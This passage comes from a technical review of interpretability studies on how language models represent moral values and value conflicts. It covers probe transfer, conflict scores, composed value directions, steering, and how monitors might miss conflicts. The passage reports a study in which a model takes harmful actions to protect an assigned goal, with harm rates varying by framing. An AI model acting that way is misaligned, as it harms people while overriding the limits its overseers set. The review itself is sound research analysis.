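| Justice | A scenario | Is it just? |
| Commonsense | A scenario | Is it morally acceptable? |

### The transfer matrix

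Xu and colleagues tested each of the five probes on all five datasets, using the layer 65% of the way through the model. In Llama, the deontology probe was 67% accurate on virtue, while the commonsense probe was 51% accurate on justice, close to chance. They argue that if the model had a single good-or-bad axis, every probe would have found it and transferred evenly to the other datasets. They conclude that the theories have distinct but entangled subspaces.

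Uneven transfer doesn't rule out a single moral axis, partly because some of the questions aren't about whether something is good or bad. If the question is whether a cruel act reflects the trait "cruel", the right answer is yes, even though the act is bad. In the utilitarian dataset, the right answer depends on which scenario comes first. A probe for moral goodness would do badly on both kinds of question, even if goodness were the model's only moral concept.

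Commonsense and justice involve similar questions, but a misplaced threshold could explain why transfer between them failed, even if both probes use the same direction. Suppose a model scores everything along one axis of goodness. Commonsense scenarios score 0 if wrong and 10 if acceptable, so the commonsense probe sets its threshold at 5. Justice scenarios score 6 if unjust and 8 if just, so the justice probe sets its threshold at 7. The commonsense probe then labels every justice scenario "just" and gets half of them right, which is no better than chance. The justice probe classifies every commonsense scenario correctly.

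Xu and colleagues also found that the probes still gave confident predictions when they transferred badly. This would happen if the scores all lay far from a misplaced threshold. The researchers standardised the activations using averages from the probe's training dataset, which does not remove any shift between datasets. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it would show whether the direction itself had failed to transfer.

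### The conflict score

For the conflict test, Xu and colleagues used the deontology and utilitarianism probes from a layer 90% of the way through the model. If the probes give probabilities p_d and p_u, the conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

A probe's confidence c ranges from 0 (undecided) to 1 (certain). Using the smaller of the two probes' confidences gives a disagreement little weight when either confidence is low.

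| p_d | p_u | Disagreement | Smaller confidence | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The last row shows a weakness of the formula. Both probes favour the same answer, yet the score is three times as high as in the row above, where they favour opposite answers.

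They then sampled scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores and had the model answer each one ten times. They measured the variation in each set of ten answers by its entropy, which is 0 if all ten agree, 0.47 if one differs and 1 if they split evenly. Scenarios with higher conflict scores tended to get more variable answers.

| Model | Scenarios | Correlation | 95% interval |
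|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 200 | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62 | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

These correlations mean that the conflict score accounts for 8–13% of the variance in entropy. Leaving out the middle half of the scores probably made the correlations larger than they would be across all scenarios.

The sample sizes are also puzzling. Xu and colleagues started with 200 scenarios for each of Mistral and Llama, and kept only those with valid A-or-B answers. They also report that fewer than 5% of answers were invalid. If that figure covers all 2,000 answers from each model, fewer than 100 answers per model were invalid, so more than 100 scenarios should have had ten valid answers.

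In Llama, nearly half of the test scenarios had a conflict score of zero. When the researchers retrained the probes on resampled data, the scores correlated at about 0.76 between versions. But of the scenarios that were among the lowest-scoring in either version, only about 29% were among the lowest-scoring in both. The score therefore ranks scenarios fairly consistently but doesn't reliably identify those without a conflict.

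### What survives the later checks

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran further checks and reported the results in its limitations section. When they reworded scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated poorly with the old ones. Steering the model along the probe directions changed its preference for A or B but didn't improve its ethical accuracy. They also had not controlled for difficulty, and a preliminary analysis suggested that complex or ambiguous scenarios might produce more probe disagreement and more variable answers.

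Difficulty could explain the whole correlation between the conflict score and entropy without being an especially strong influence on either. If difficulty correlated at 0.6 with both, those two links alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between the score and entropy, which is almost exactly the result for Mistral.

The steering result suggests another explanation. Like the privacy judgement probe, both probes may partly detect the answer the model is about to give, which here is often "A" or "B". They would then tend to agree when one letter is much more likely than the other and to disagree when the two are about equally likely, which is also when the model's answers vary. Probe disagreement would therefore predict variable answers even if neither probe detected anything related to a moral theory.

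Xu and colleagues maintain that the transfer pattern still holds because it is descriptive and doesn't depend on any causal claim. The matrix does describe how well probes trained on one ETHICS dataset work on another, but the rewording result makes it harder to interpret as a map of moral theories. If rewording a scenario can change a probe's prediction, the commonsense probe may fail on justice simply because the justice prompts use different words. The correlation with entropy also still holds as an observation in three models, but its cause is unknown.

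### Whether the two probes can disagree

Two probes disagree in a meaningful sense only if their scores measure the same thing. Suppose a prompt describes the assistant telling the manager Dana's diagnosis, includes the excuse that he had to plan her duties, and ends with the question of whether this should occur. A deontology probe might give 0.2, meaning that the excuse probably doesn't justify the disclosure. A utilitarianism probe trained on pairs of scenarios might give 0.9, meaning that the first scenario is probably preferable to the second, but this prompt has no second scenario. The formula gives a conflict of 0.42 even though the two scores don't contradict each other.

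A better test would label every scenario with what each theory recommends and train both probes on the same prompts. The probes would also have to be accurate on new scenarios where the theories diverge. Even then, a disagreement might only show that the model represents what each theory recommends, just as a philosophy student can explain how Kant and Bentham would differ without feeling torn. The same problem would arise if researchers compared a privacy probe trained on information flows with a helpfulness probe trained on pairs of responses.

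In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) train probes to score five ethical theories on the same piece of text. Models reason about a moral problem in four steps, and a second language model divides 100 points among the theories for each step. The probes predict this division from the reasoning model's activations. In two large models, the predictions were 17–22% closer to the second model's division (measured by KL divergence, a distance between distributions) than those of a baseline that used only the step number.

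The mixtures describe the considerations in the reasoning, and different considerations can lead to the same verdict. Huang and colleagues give the example of whether a doctor should break confidentiality to prevent harm. One model might weigh consequences throughout, while another moves from duty to character to costs and benefits. Both might conclude that the doctor should disclose.

### Moral, grammatical and economic good

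In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) varied two kinds of value within the same sentences. They wrote 68 sentences in which the morality of an action and the number of grammatical errors varied independently. In another 68, they varied the price of an object in the background of the action, such as a watch. Models rated the sentences on each kind of value from −10 to 10.

People's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05, compared with 0.58 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.33 for Gemma 2 9B. Qwen gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children, but 9.29 to another about spending retirement savings on clean water. Grammar and price had little effect on ratings of morality, so the influence was mostly in the other direction. Newer closed models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, kept morality and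 grammar about as separate as people did.

Cho and colleagues then found a difference-in-means direction for each kind of value in three open models. Projections onto the moral and grammatical directions were correlated in all three, reaching 0.75 in one layer of Qwen. They were correlated even in Mistral Small 24B, whose grammar ratings were not significantly more tied to morality than people's were, so an overlap in the activations need not cause a clear overlap in behaviour. The correlations also varied by layer. In Qwen, moral and economic projections had a correlation of 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one.

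The interventions are better evidence that moral content interferes with judgements of grammar and price. When Cho and colleagues removed or reversed the projection onto the moral direction, both kinds of rating became more accurate. In Qwen, the correlation between rated and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. This makes it more plausible that a shared sense of "good" also links privacy and helpfulness.

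### Rule-based and consequence-based framing

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) also crosses two factors but finds much less overlap. Shi asked models whether an action was acceptable, either under a stated rule or given its effects on those involved. Half of the examples in each group were acceptable. Shi then trained one probe for the framing (rule or effects) and another for the verdict in Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen, projections onto the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the verdict. The verdict direction showed the reverse pattern, and the two sets of projections correlated at only 0.03.

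Shi calls the directions orthogonal based on this last figure, but it measures how scores vary together across examples, not the angle between the directions. The low correlation also results largely from the balanced design. If framing and verdict are unrelated in the data and each projection closely tracks its own label, the projections can't be strongly correlated with each other.

Steering shows that the framing and verdict directions cannot be controlled independently. On examples where the right verdict was "acceptable", steering Qwen towards one framing raised the log-odds of "acceptable" by 2.24. Steering against the verdict direction at the same strength lowered them by 1.11. The supposed framing direction thus affected the verdict about twice as much as the verdict direction did.

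The framing probe may also rely on wording. It was 100% accurate on test questions that used the training templates, but 59% accurate on 32 newly written ones. Random guessing would score at least that high about one time in five. A simple keyword detector was 75% accurate. When Shi held out the ETHICS deontology examples, where both framings start with nearly the same words, accuracy on them was 52%.

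In each of ten pairs of new questions, the verdict that was right under the rule was wrong given the consequences. Steering raised accuracy on the rule-framed questions from four out of ten to seven, and left it at eight out of ten on the consequence-framed ones. Shi argues that this rules out a general push towards "acceptable". But such a push could have the same effect if "acceptable" was the right answer to the three questions whose answers changed, and the push was too weak to change the model's other answers.

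Whether a model uses its representation of moral framing may depend on training. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) reports that this representation was linearly decodable in a pretrained model but had no causal effect on the model's judgement. In the instruction-tuned version, the same representation did affect the judgement.

### Directions for ten values at once

In psychology, Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for this circle in Qwen 2.5 7B. For each value, they computed the difference in means between responses that expressed it and responses that did not. They did this with and without a system prompt telling the model to hold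 the value, then took the direction the two versions had in common.

Two principal components captured 72.5% of the variance among the ten directions, and the values formed clusters that partly matched Schwartz's theory. When Han and colleagues grouped the values into his four broader categories, the fit to his circle had an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7. Adding the original value vectors to the activations made models endorse the corresponding values more strongly on a questionnaire, so the vectors affect behaviour.

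If conflicting values point in opposing directions, a monitor could easily miss the conflicts. Suppose the directions for two values are 120° apart, at u = (1, 0) and v = (−0.5, 0.87). A request that involves only the first value, with strength 5, scores 5 on u. A request that involves both values, each with strength 5, has activation 5u + 5v, which scores 2.5 on each direction. A monitor that flags a conflict only when both scores exceed 3 would miss this one. If the directions were 180° apart, the two contributions would cancel completely.

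The circle doesn't show that the directions are opposed in this way, because principal component analysis normally removes whatever the vectors have in common, as it can with pairs of privacy scenarios. Values on opposite sides of the circle could therefore have similar directions in the model.

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether value probes trained on abstract text also work on concrete text. They trained probes for ten values, including equality, curiosity and rest, on short explanations of sentences about each value. In six models, the matching probe generally scored higher than the other nine on new explanations, on stories about events and on the reasoning behind decisions.

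Every sentence about a value had to contain its name, and unrelated sentences had to avoid it, so the probes could have learned to detect the word. But word detection would not easily explain their success on stories. One story about curiosity describes children spending hours deciphering a diary they have found, and never uses the word "curiosity". The probes therefore seem to capture something broader than the word. However, each text in the test had only one value label, so the results don't show how the probes behave when two values matter at once.

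Steering along the probe directions changed how models judged stories and which actions they chose, but not whether they judged an abstract passage relevant to a value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. A simpler explanation is the way they selected examples. They removed stories and decisions on which the model was already nearly certain, but the abstract passages were mostly clear-cut. Steering would change clear-cut judgments less, because adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but 99.9% only to 99.96%.

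### Whether dilemmas have directions of their own

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for directions specific to moral conflicts. The study uses Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into six foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each foundation in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, using pairs of moral sentences and matched neutral ones. The average cosine similarity between the six directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 between directions for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic.

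In a third comparison, the non-moral concepts all used the same pool of neutral sentences, and their average cosine rose to 0.53, which shows how much the choice of neutral examples matters. This supports the earlier explanation that the refusal directions found by Joad and colleagues had cosines of around 0.5 because most of them used the same benign prompts. The moral probes had separate neutral sentences, so they seem to share something more, although Reblitz-Richardson notes that it could be emotional charge. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes moral concepts in two larger models as partly disentangled.

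Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes to distinguish neutral sentences from 15 kinds of dilemma, one for each pair of foundations. In one dilemma that sets care against authority, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's agony. On average, the plane spanned by the two relevant foundations contained about 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length, compared with about 4% for planes spanned by two unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that most of the remaining 88% represents the conflict itself.

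That remainder could have other sources. Each dilemma probe was trained on only 16 dilemmas and 16 neutral sentences, with 2,048 entries per activation, so much of its direction may be noise. It would also pick up anything else that distinguishes dilemmas from neutral sentences, such as their topics. A better control would use sentences in which care and authority favour the same act, such as a nurse following protocol to relieve a patient's pain. If the remainder reliably distinguished new dilemmas from these sentences, that would be much better evidence that the model represents the conflict.

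## Predicting how a model resolves a conflict between two values

A monitor could predict which value a model will favor without determining whether the model registers a conflict. Doing this separately for each pair of values would take many labels. For example, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) selects 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models, which form 2,145 pairs. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) tests whether labels for some pairs can be used to make predictions for the others.

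### From judged answers to a margin

Che and Wu wrote 379 requests in which two of ten values conflict, without naming the values. One user wants to knock down a wasp nest above the front door tonight, which sets harmlessness against helpfulness. Another wants to put a friend's breakup story in a newsletter, with the friend's permission, which sets privacy against autonomy. A priority clause in the system prompt states which value should come first, and a second version of the prompt reverses the order. The model answers both versions several times. Another language model, Kimi K2.6, then scores from 0 to 100 how well each answer preserves each value. The judged margin is the difference between the two scores, so an answer that scores 90 for privacy and 30 for autonomy has a judged margin of +60.

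Che and Wu first subtract the average activation for each version of the clause, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting which version the prompt contains. For each pair of values, they then fit a linear probe that predicts the judged margin from the activation. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, are the pair's direction. They stack these directions and use a singular value decomposition to find the few dimensions that best capture them. These dimensions form the rows of a matrix A, which has a single row in most of the experiments. Finally, they give each value i a loading λᵢ, chosen so that the difference between two values' loadings matches the projection of that pair's direction onto A as closely as possible.

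The predicted priority margin for value i over value j is

m_ij = (λᵢ − λⱼ)ᵀAh

where h is the standardised activation. A positive margin favours i. Each loading belongs to a value and not to a pair, so the formula also covers pairs without labels, provided that other pairs link the two values.

Suppose activations have two entries, and researchers have labels for honesty against helpfulness and for privacy against honesty, but none for privacy against helpfulness. The two fitted directions are (1, 0) and (0.28, 0.96). The axis that best captures both is (0.8, 0.6), and each direction has a projection of 0.8 onto it. Honesty's loading should therefore be 0.8 higher than helpfulness's, and privacy's should be 0.8 higher than honesty's. This holds if the loadings are −0.8 for helpfulness, 0 for honesty and 0.8 for privacy. Privacy's loading is then 1.6 higher than helpfulness's, so the composed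 direction for that pair is 1.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.28, 0.96).

Che and Wu call λᵢᵀAh the potential of value i. The table gives the potentials for two activations.

| Value | Loading | Potential at h = (1, 2) | Potential at h = (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Honesty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness | −0.8 | −1.6 | 0.8 |

The margin for privacy over helpfulness is 3.2 at the first activation and −1.6 at the second, so the method predicts that the first answer will protect privacy and the second will favour helpfulness. It makes these predictions without a label for that pair.

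### Predicting unseen pairs

Che and Wu tested five models from the Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Phi-4 families. They left out one pair of values at a time, composed a direction for it from the other pairs' directions, and used that direction to rank the model's answers. The mean AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. Composed directions did nearly as well as directions fitted to the pair itself when one of the two values was helpfulness or autonomy. They did worse on pairs of protective values, such as honesty and privacy.

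These scores come from activations averaged over the whole answer, so they measure how well the method works on answers the model has already written. To predict an answer in advance, Che and Wu used the activations at the last token of the prompt. In this test they did use labels from the target pair to set the weight on the shared axis, the layer and the calibration. Across three sizes of Qwen and three pairs, the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier given only the text.

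The early scores are not directly comparable with the 0.69 to 0.81 for unseen pairs, because they use target labels and pool both versions of the clause. Pooling lets a predictor gain from knowing which value the prompt puts first, and that knowledge alone gives an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.72. The text classifier therefore learned almost nothing useful from the requests, which isn't surprising given that it counted words and word pairs and had only 119 training requests. Beating it doesn't show that the activations contain more than a careful reader could infer from the prompt.

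*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) uses a better control, a second model that did not write any of the answers. Llama 3.3 70B received 100 requests with a mild conflict of values, such as one for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend, and asked for clarification on 42 of them. A probe on its activations at the end of the prompt predicted when it would ask, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 when it used the activations of a 1B Llama model instead. Some of the signal evidently reflects how ambiguous the request is, which any competent model can represent. The rest may be specific to the larger model's decision, although a larger model may also represent the ambiguity in more detail.

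Che and Wu's most useful result for a deployed assistant is that their readout can predict the outcome of requests with no priority clause. They trained it on prompts with clauses and froze it. On requests without clauses, its predictions before generation had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79, while the text classifier scored 0.47 to 0.54. The readout must therefore respond to something other than the wording of the clause.

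### Steering along composed directions

Che and Wu also steered Qwen 2.5 7B on plain requests. Instead of adding a fixed amount to each activation, they set its projection onto a unit direction u to a fixed value α:

h′ = h + (α − u·h)u

They compared a positive α with a negative α of the same size and measured how far the judged margin moved between the two. The margin can range from −100 to +100.

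| Direction | Mean swing over eight pairs | Labels from the target pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the pair | 59.0 | Yes |
| Composed from other pairs | 42.8 | No |
| Random | 3.2 | No |

Steering with the composed directions moved all eight pairs the intended way. The judge rated these answers about 85 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 88 under random steering, so incoherence probably doesn't explain the shift. But the averages come from 40 answers per pair and setting, and each pair was compared with only one random direction. Che and Wu give no uncertainty intervals and note that individual random directions can also cause large changes. The test requests also overlapped with those they had used to choose the layer and strength.

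### Where composition fails

Before collecting data on the six pairs of protective values, Che and Wu predicted their order from the other ten pairs. They correctly placed non-manipulation above wellbeing in two Qwen models, but predicted the wrong order for honesty and privacy. When they resampled the requests, the sign was wrong in 88% of resamples for Qwen 2.5 14B and 85% for Mistral 7B. Noise around zero would give the wrong sign about half the time, so the ten pairs were consistently misleading about honesty and privacy.

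Privacy appeared in only one of those ten pairs, the one with autonomy, so its loading depended entirely on that link. Connecting privacy to honesty took two more links, from autonomy to wellbeing and from wellbeing to honesty. The last link was also weak, because in Mistral the direction for honesty and wellbeing depended on 9 to 27 answers that went against the usual outcome for their clause. In the three-value example, reversing the sign of the privacy–honesty gap would leave privacy and helpfulness with equal loadings, and the method could no longer predict anything about them.

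Adding more pairs to the graph helped in some cases but not others. With sixteen pairs in the graph and honesty–privacy left out, the sign was right in 97% of resamples for Qwen 2.5 14B but only 51% for Mistral. Separately, in Mistral and Qwen 2.5 7B, the fairness–privacy direction was almost perpendicular to the shared axis. The axis therefore carries hardly any information about the outcome for that pair, and even a correct sign is of little use.

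### What one shared axis means for separability

When A has a single row, every margin is a gap between loadings multiplied by the same number, Ah. AUROC depends only on the ranking of answers, so within a layer only the sign of the gap affects it. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the AUROC for honesty and privacy was 0.93, even though the gap between their loadings was only 0.007.

The ten loadings therefore contribute less than the formula suggests. In every pair that opposed a protective value to helpfulness or autonomy, the protective value lay on the same side, so a rule that always puts it there would give the same signs without any loadings. Composition adds something only for pairs of protective values, and it performs worst on those pairs.

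Adding a second dimension changed AUROC by at most 0.017 on the pairs Che and Wu tested. Their steering results also suggest that the pairs share one control. They applied the direction fitted to each of the ten pairs to the other nine, and in 86% of these 90 combinations the margin moved the intended way by more than 10 points. A developer who used one of these directions to make an assistant more protective of Dana's diagnosis would probably also make it more cautious about wasp nests.

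This is evidence against independent control along these particular directions. It doesn't show that privacy and helpfulness lack directions of their own, because the probes learn only what predicts the balance between two values. If privacy lay along (1, 0) and helpfulness along (0, 1), a probe for the balance would find (1, −1) scaled to length 1, and that direction alone wouldn't reveal the other dimension.

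The shared axis also misses most of each pair's direction. Che and Wu compared each pair's own direction with an axis built without that pair. The cosine was 0.19 to 0.45 for the original ten pairs and 0.01 to 0.18 for pairs of two protective values. Even at 0.45, the axis captures only about 20% of the direction's squared length. Much of the remainder may be noise, since for pairs involving helpfulness or autonomy, directions fitted to the pair predicted only slightly better than composed ones.

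In Qwen 2.5 7B, the axis partly overlaps with the refusal direction. The two had a cosine of 0.3 to 0.5, and removing the refusal direction left most of the predictive signal intact. The table compares how well the composed directions and a refusal direction predict unseen pairs.

| Model | Gain in AUROC over the refusal direction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.12 |
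| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Mistral refused outright in only five of its 15,160 answers, too few to estimate a refusal direction, but its composed directions still worked. So the axis seems to capture more than outright refusal, at least in the larger models. It may still be a general axis of caution that also covers partial answers and warnings. Removing one refusal direction would not remove all of this caution, given the evidence that refusal has several directions.

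Other studies suggest that one axis can't describe everything about how models represent values. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 20 human values and compared the angles between them with Schwartz's circle of values, which needs two dimensions. For the best method, the rank correlation was 0.51 in a base version of Qwen 3.5 9B and 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version. However, they first subtracted the average of all 20 directions, which would remove any component that the values share. Both findings could be true if values differ in several ways but a single shared component decides most trade-offs between caution and permissiveness.

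The axis also doesn't seem to be a general mechanism for settling conflicts. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B contradictory formatting instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and fewer than five. In some prompts the system prompt contradicted the user, and in others a chief executive contradicted an intern. Probes predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC above 0.89, but the directions for the two kinds of conflict had cosines near zero. These cosines alone are weak evidence against a common axis, but they don't suggest one either.

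### Privacy, detection and near ties

Che and Wu did not test privacy against helpfulness. Their longer system prompts included a rule that put privacy above helpfulness, but only as background. The closest pair they tested was privacy and autonomy, with 20 requests. Privacy–helpfulness resembles the pairs on which composition worked well, since it opposes a protective value to a permissive one. The method might well handle it too, but that is a guess from the pattern in other pairs.

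Their definition of privacy is also narrower than contextual integrity. The judge scores answers on "protecting personal or sensitive information", not on whether a disclosure suits its context. In the newsletter request, the friend has agreed to share the story, so passing it on may be appropriate, but an answer that does so would probably still get a low privacy score. A readout trained on such scores could measure how much an answer withholds rather than whether it respects privacy.

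The method predicts which value will win once someone has specified that a request opposes privacy to helpfulness. It can't detect the conflict itself because it puts both values on one shared axis. A conflict of the kind described earlier requires strong pulls from both values, but in the three-value example the potentials for privacy and helpfulness always have opposite signs or are both zero. Probe disagreement has other problems, but it is at least an attempt to measure the conflict.

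Che and Wu also drop every answer whose judged margin is smaller than 15 points either way. In the Qwen models, 81.2% of judgments on the original ten pairs were decisive by this standard, but only 45.6% of those on the protective pairs were. The cutoff can exclude both nearly ideal answers and poor ones. If the assistant tells the manager that Dana is on leave until Thursday, which is nearly ideal, the judge might give it 95 for privacy and 85 for helpfulness, a margin of only 10. A vague answer that leaks a little and helps a little might score 30 and 25, and would also be dropped.

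A model can also ask a clarifying question, which may favour neither value. Jalal-Kamali's results suggest that models have a separate direction for doing so. Steering along that direction lowered the share of clarifying questions from 40% to 0% or raised it to 86%, depending on the sign. Removing the direction cut the share from 42% to 18% on one half of the requests and from 46% to 10% on the other, while removing a random direction made little difference. The manager's assistant could ask what he needs to plan. A method that only predicts whether the model will favour privacy or helpfulness would miss this response.

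### Whether models have stable priorities

Predicting outcomes from loadings makes sense only if a model's choices have some order to them. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's priorities as a graph. Each value or instruction is a node, and an arrow runs from A to B if the model favours A over B in a given context. The arrows can change with the user, the conversation so far or the information available. For instance, a novelist might want creativity to come before accuracy, and a researcher might want the reverse. The arrows can also form a cycle, in which the model favours A over B, B over C and C over A. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

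Che and Wu's formula rules out cycles at any one activation, because the margins are differences between potentials and therefore satisfy m_ij + m_jk = m_ik. With one axis, the formula allows only two strict rankings within a layer, the order of the loadings and its reverse, as the two activations in the table show. Different requests produce different activations, so a model could still form a cycle across requests. The experiments test predictions for single pairs and don't check whether the margins satisfy the equation.

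In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested directly for cycles by asking five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and sanctity. Each model judged twelve sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely choices all fitted a single ranking of the principles. If the choices for all 21 pairs of principles were random, only 0.24% of sets would be expected to fit a ranking (7! of the 2²¹ possible patterns).

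But the rankings were neither firm nor stable. The model gave the favoured option at least 90% probability in every pair for only 8 of the 60 sets. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. The models answered with a single token and no reasoning, which may have made them less consistent than in ordinary use.

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, which hid this instability. Four of the five models then had a clear ranking, and the four rankings were very similar. For three of these four models, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. An invented example with three violations shows how this can happen.

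| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Ranking, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% | None, because the choices form a cycle |
| Second set | 40% | 60% | 90% | B, A, C |
| Average | 65% | 75% | 65% | A, B, C |

Loadings fitted to many requests at once could also produce a ranking that exists only in the averages. Che and Wu's tests on unseen requests partly guard against this, because such a ranking would predict individual answers poorly.

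*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) offers another possible explanation for cycles, which is that a model switches between several internally consistent rankings. In seven open models, no single ranking with independent noise could explain the choices, and a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better. The same was true of factual questions. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities has more people took the equivalent of almost five rankings. Since those answers don't depend on values, several rankings need not mean several sets of values.

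Some broad priorities hold across settings. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) reports that three models consistently favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection when advising on everyday dilemmas. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes stayed the same across these formats, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

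How a model resolves a conflict also depends on the form of the question and the role it plays. Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, built ConflictScope, which generates scenarios in which two chosen values conflict. Models favoured protective values such as harmlessness less in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones, and favoured personal values such as autonomy more. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, asked ten models to argue for one side of a dilemma or the other. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, support for the value was highest when the role favoured it, lowest when the role opposed it, and in between with no role. An assistant that acts for the manager may therefore rank privacy differently from one that acts for Dana.

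Explicit instructions have a smaller effect. In ConflictScope, adding a detailed ranking of values to the system prompt brought models' choices 14% closer to that ranking. The effect seems to vary widely between pairs of values. Che and Wu excluded harmlessness versus privacy from the prediction tests because the priority clause alone nearly determined which value won in all five of their models.

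The closest behavioural parallel to value loadings comes from Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They gave Qwen 2.5 32B conflicts in which it could achieve a goal only by doing harm. They first had the model compare 14 goals with one another and 18 harms with one another, and from these comparisons they gave each goal a score G for importance and each harm a score H for severity. They then predicted the log-odds that the model would choose the harmful option:

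D = α + β_G G − β_H H

Together, goal importance and harm severity explained 56% of the variance across held-out conflicts (R² = 0.558), although none of the earlier comparisons had paired a goal with a harm. Importance alone explained 23%, and severity alone explained 30%. Fitting a separate effect for each goal and harm directly to the conflicts raised the figure to 81%. The model's choices were therefore largely additive, but the importance and severity estimates from the earlier comparisons accounted for only part of them.

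These priorities shifted when the same conflicts appeared in other forms. Placing a conflict in a fictional scenario lowered the log-odds of harm by about 7.5. A conflict with log-odds of 5, or a 99% chance of harm, would drop to about −2.5, or 8%. The conflicts stayed in mostly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Requiring the model to respond with a tool call instead of a sentence raised the rate of harmful choices from 48% to 74%.

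The largest change came when the model had to find the facts itself. The model took the harmful action in 45% of runs when the prompt stated the facts and said that only this action would save the goal. The rate fell to 25% when the model had to work out which action would save the goal, and to 3% when it also had to search a mailbox for the facts. In 84% of the mailbox runs, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. An assistant that has to search through files to find Dana's note might similarly never reach the choice between privacy and helpfulness, and a predicted margin between the two would then be little help in predicting what it does.

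## Steering studies of side effects and uniqueness

Unlike probing, steering provides evidence that a direction affects behaviour. If a developer adds a direction to the activations and the assistant stops telling the manager about Dana's illness, that direction clearly influences what the assistant does. This doesn't show that privacy is separate from the model's other concepts, because adding the direction might also have made the assistant curt. It also doesn't show that the direction is the only one that represents privacy, since a quite different direction might have worked just as well.

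### Side effects on other safety behaviours

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) measures how steering one safety behaviour changes others in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It groups 18 datasets into nine perspectives, which do not include privacy or helpfulness: refusal, explicit bias, implicit bias, two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a given text and inventing facts), social behaviours such as flattery, reasoning, epistemic integrity and normative judgement.

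They steered the models to refuse less, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, using five methods. Two of these remove a difference-in-means direction from the activations, one adds such a direction, and two add a principal component. Siu and colleagues summarise the side effects in a single number, which they call entanglement:

E = √( (1/n) Σ (y′ − y)² )

Here y and y′ are a model's scores on one off-target dataset before and after steering, and the sum runs over all n such datasets. Squaring gives large changes extra weight and counts gains and losses alike. If one of four datasets changes by 20 points and the others stay the same, E is √(400/4) = 10. If all four change by 5 points, E is 5, although the changes add up to 20 in both cases.

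In the worst cases, scores for social behaviours fell by 76%, and scores for commonsense morality fell by 26% when the target was refusal. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers 25% to the right and another's 28% to the left. The table gives average entanglement in percentage points, excluding the political questions.

| Steered behaviour | Social behaviours | Commonsense morality | Epistemic integrity | Reasoning |
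|---|---|---|---|---|
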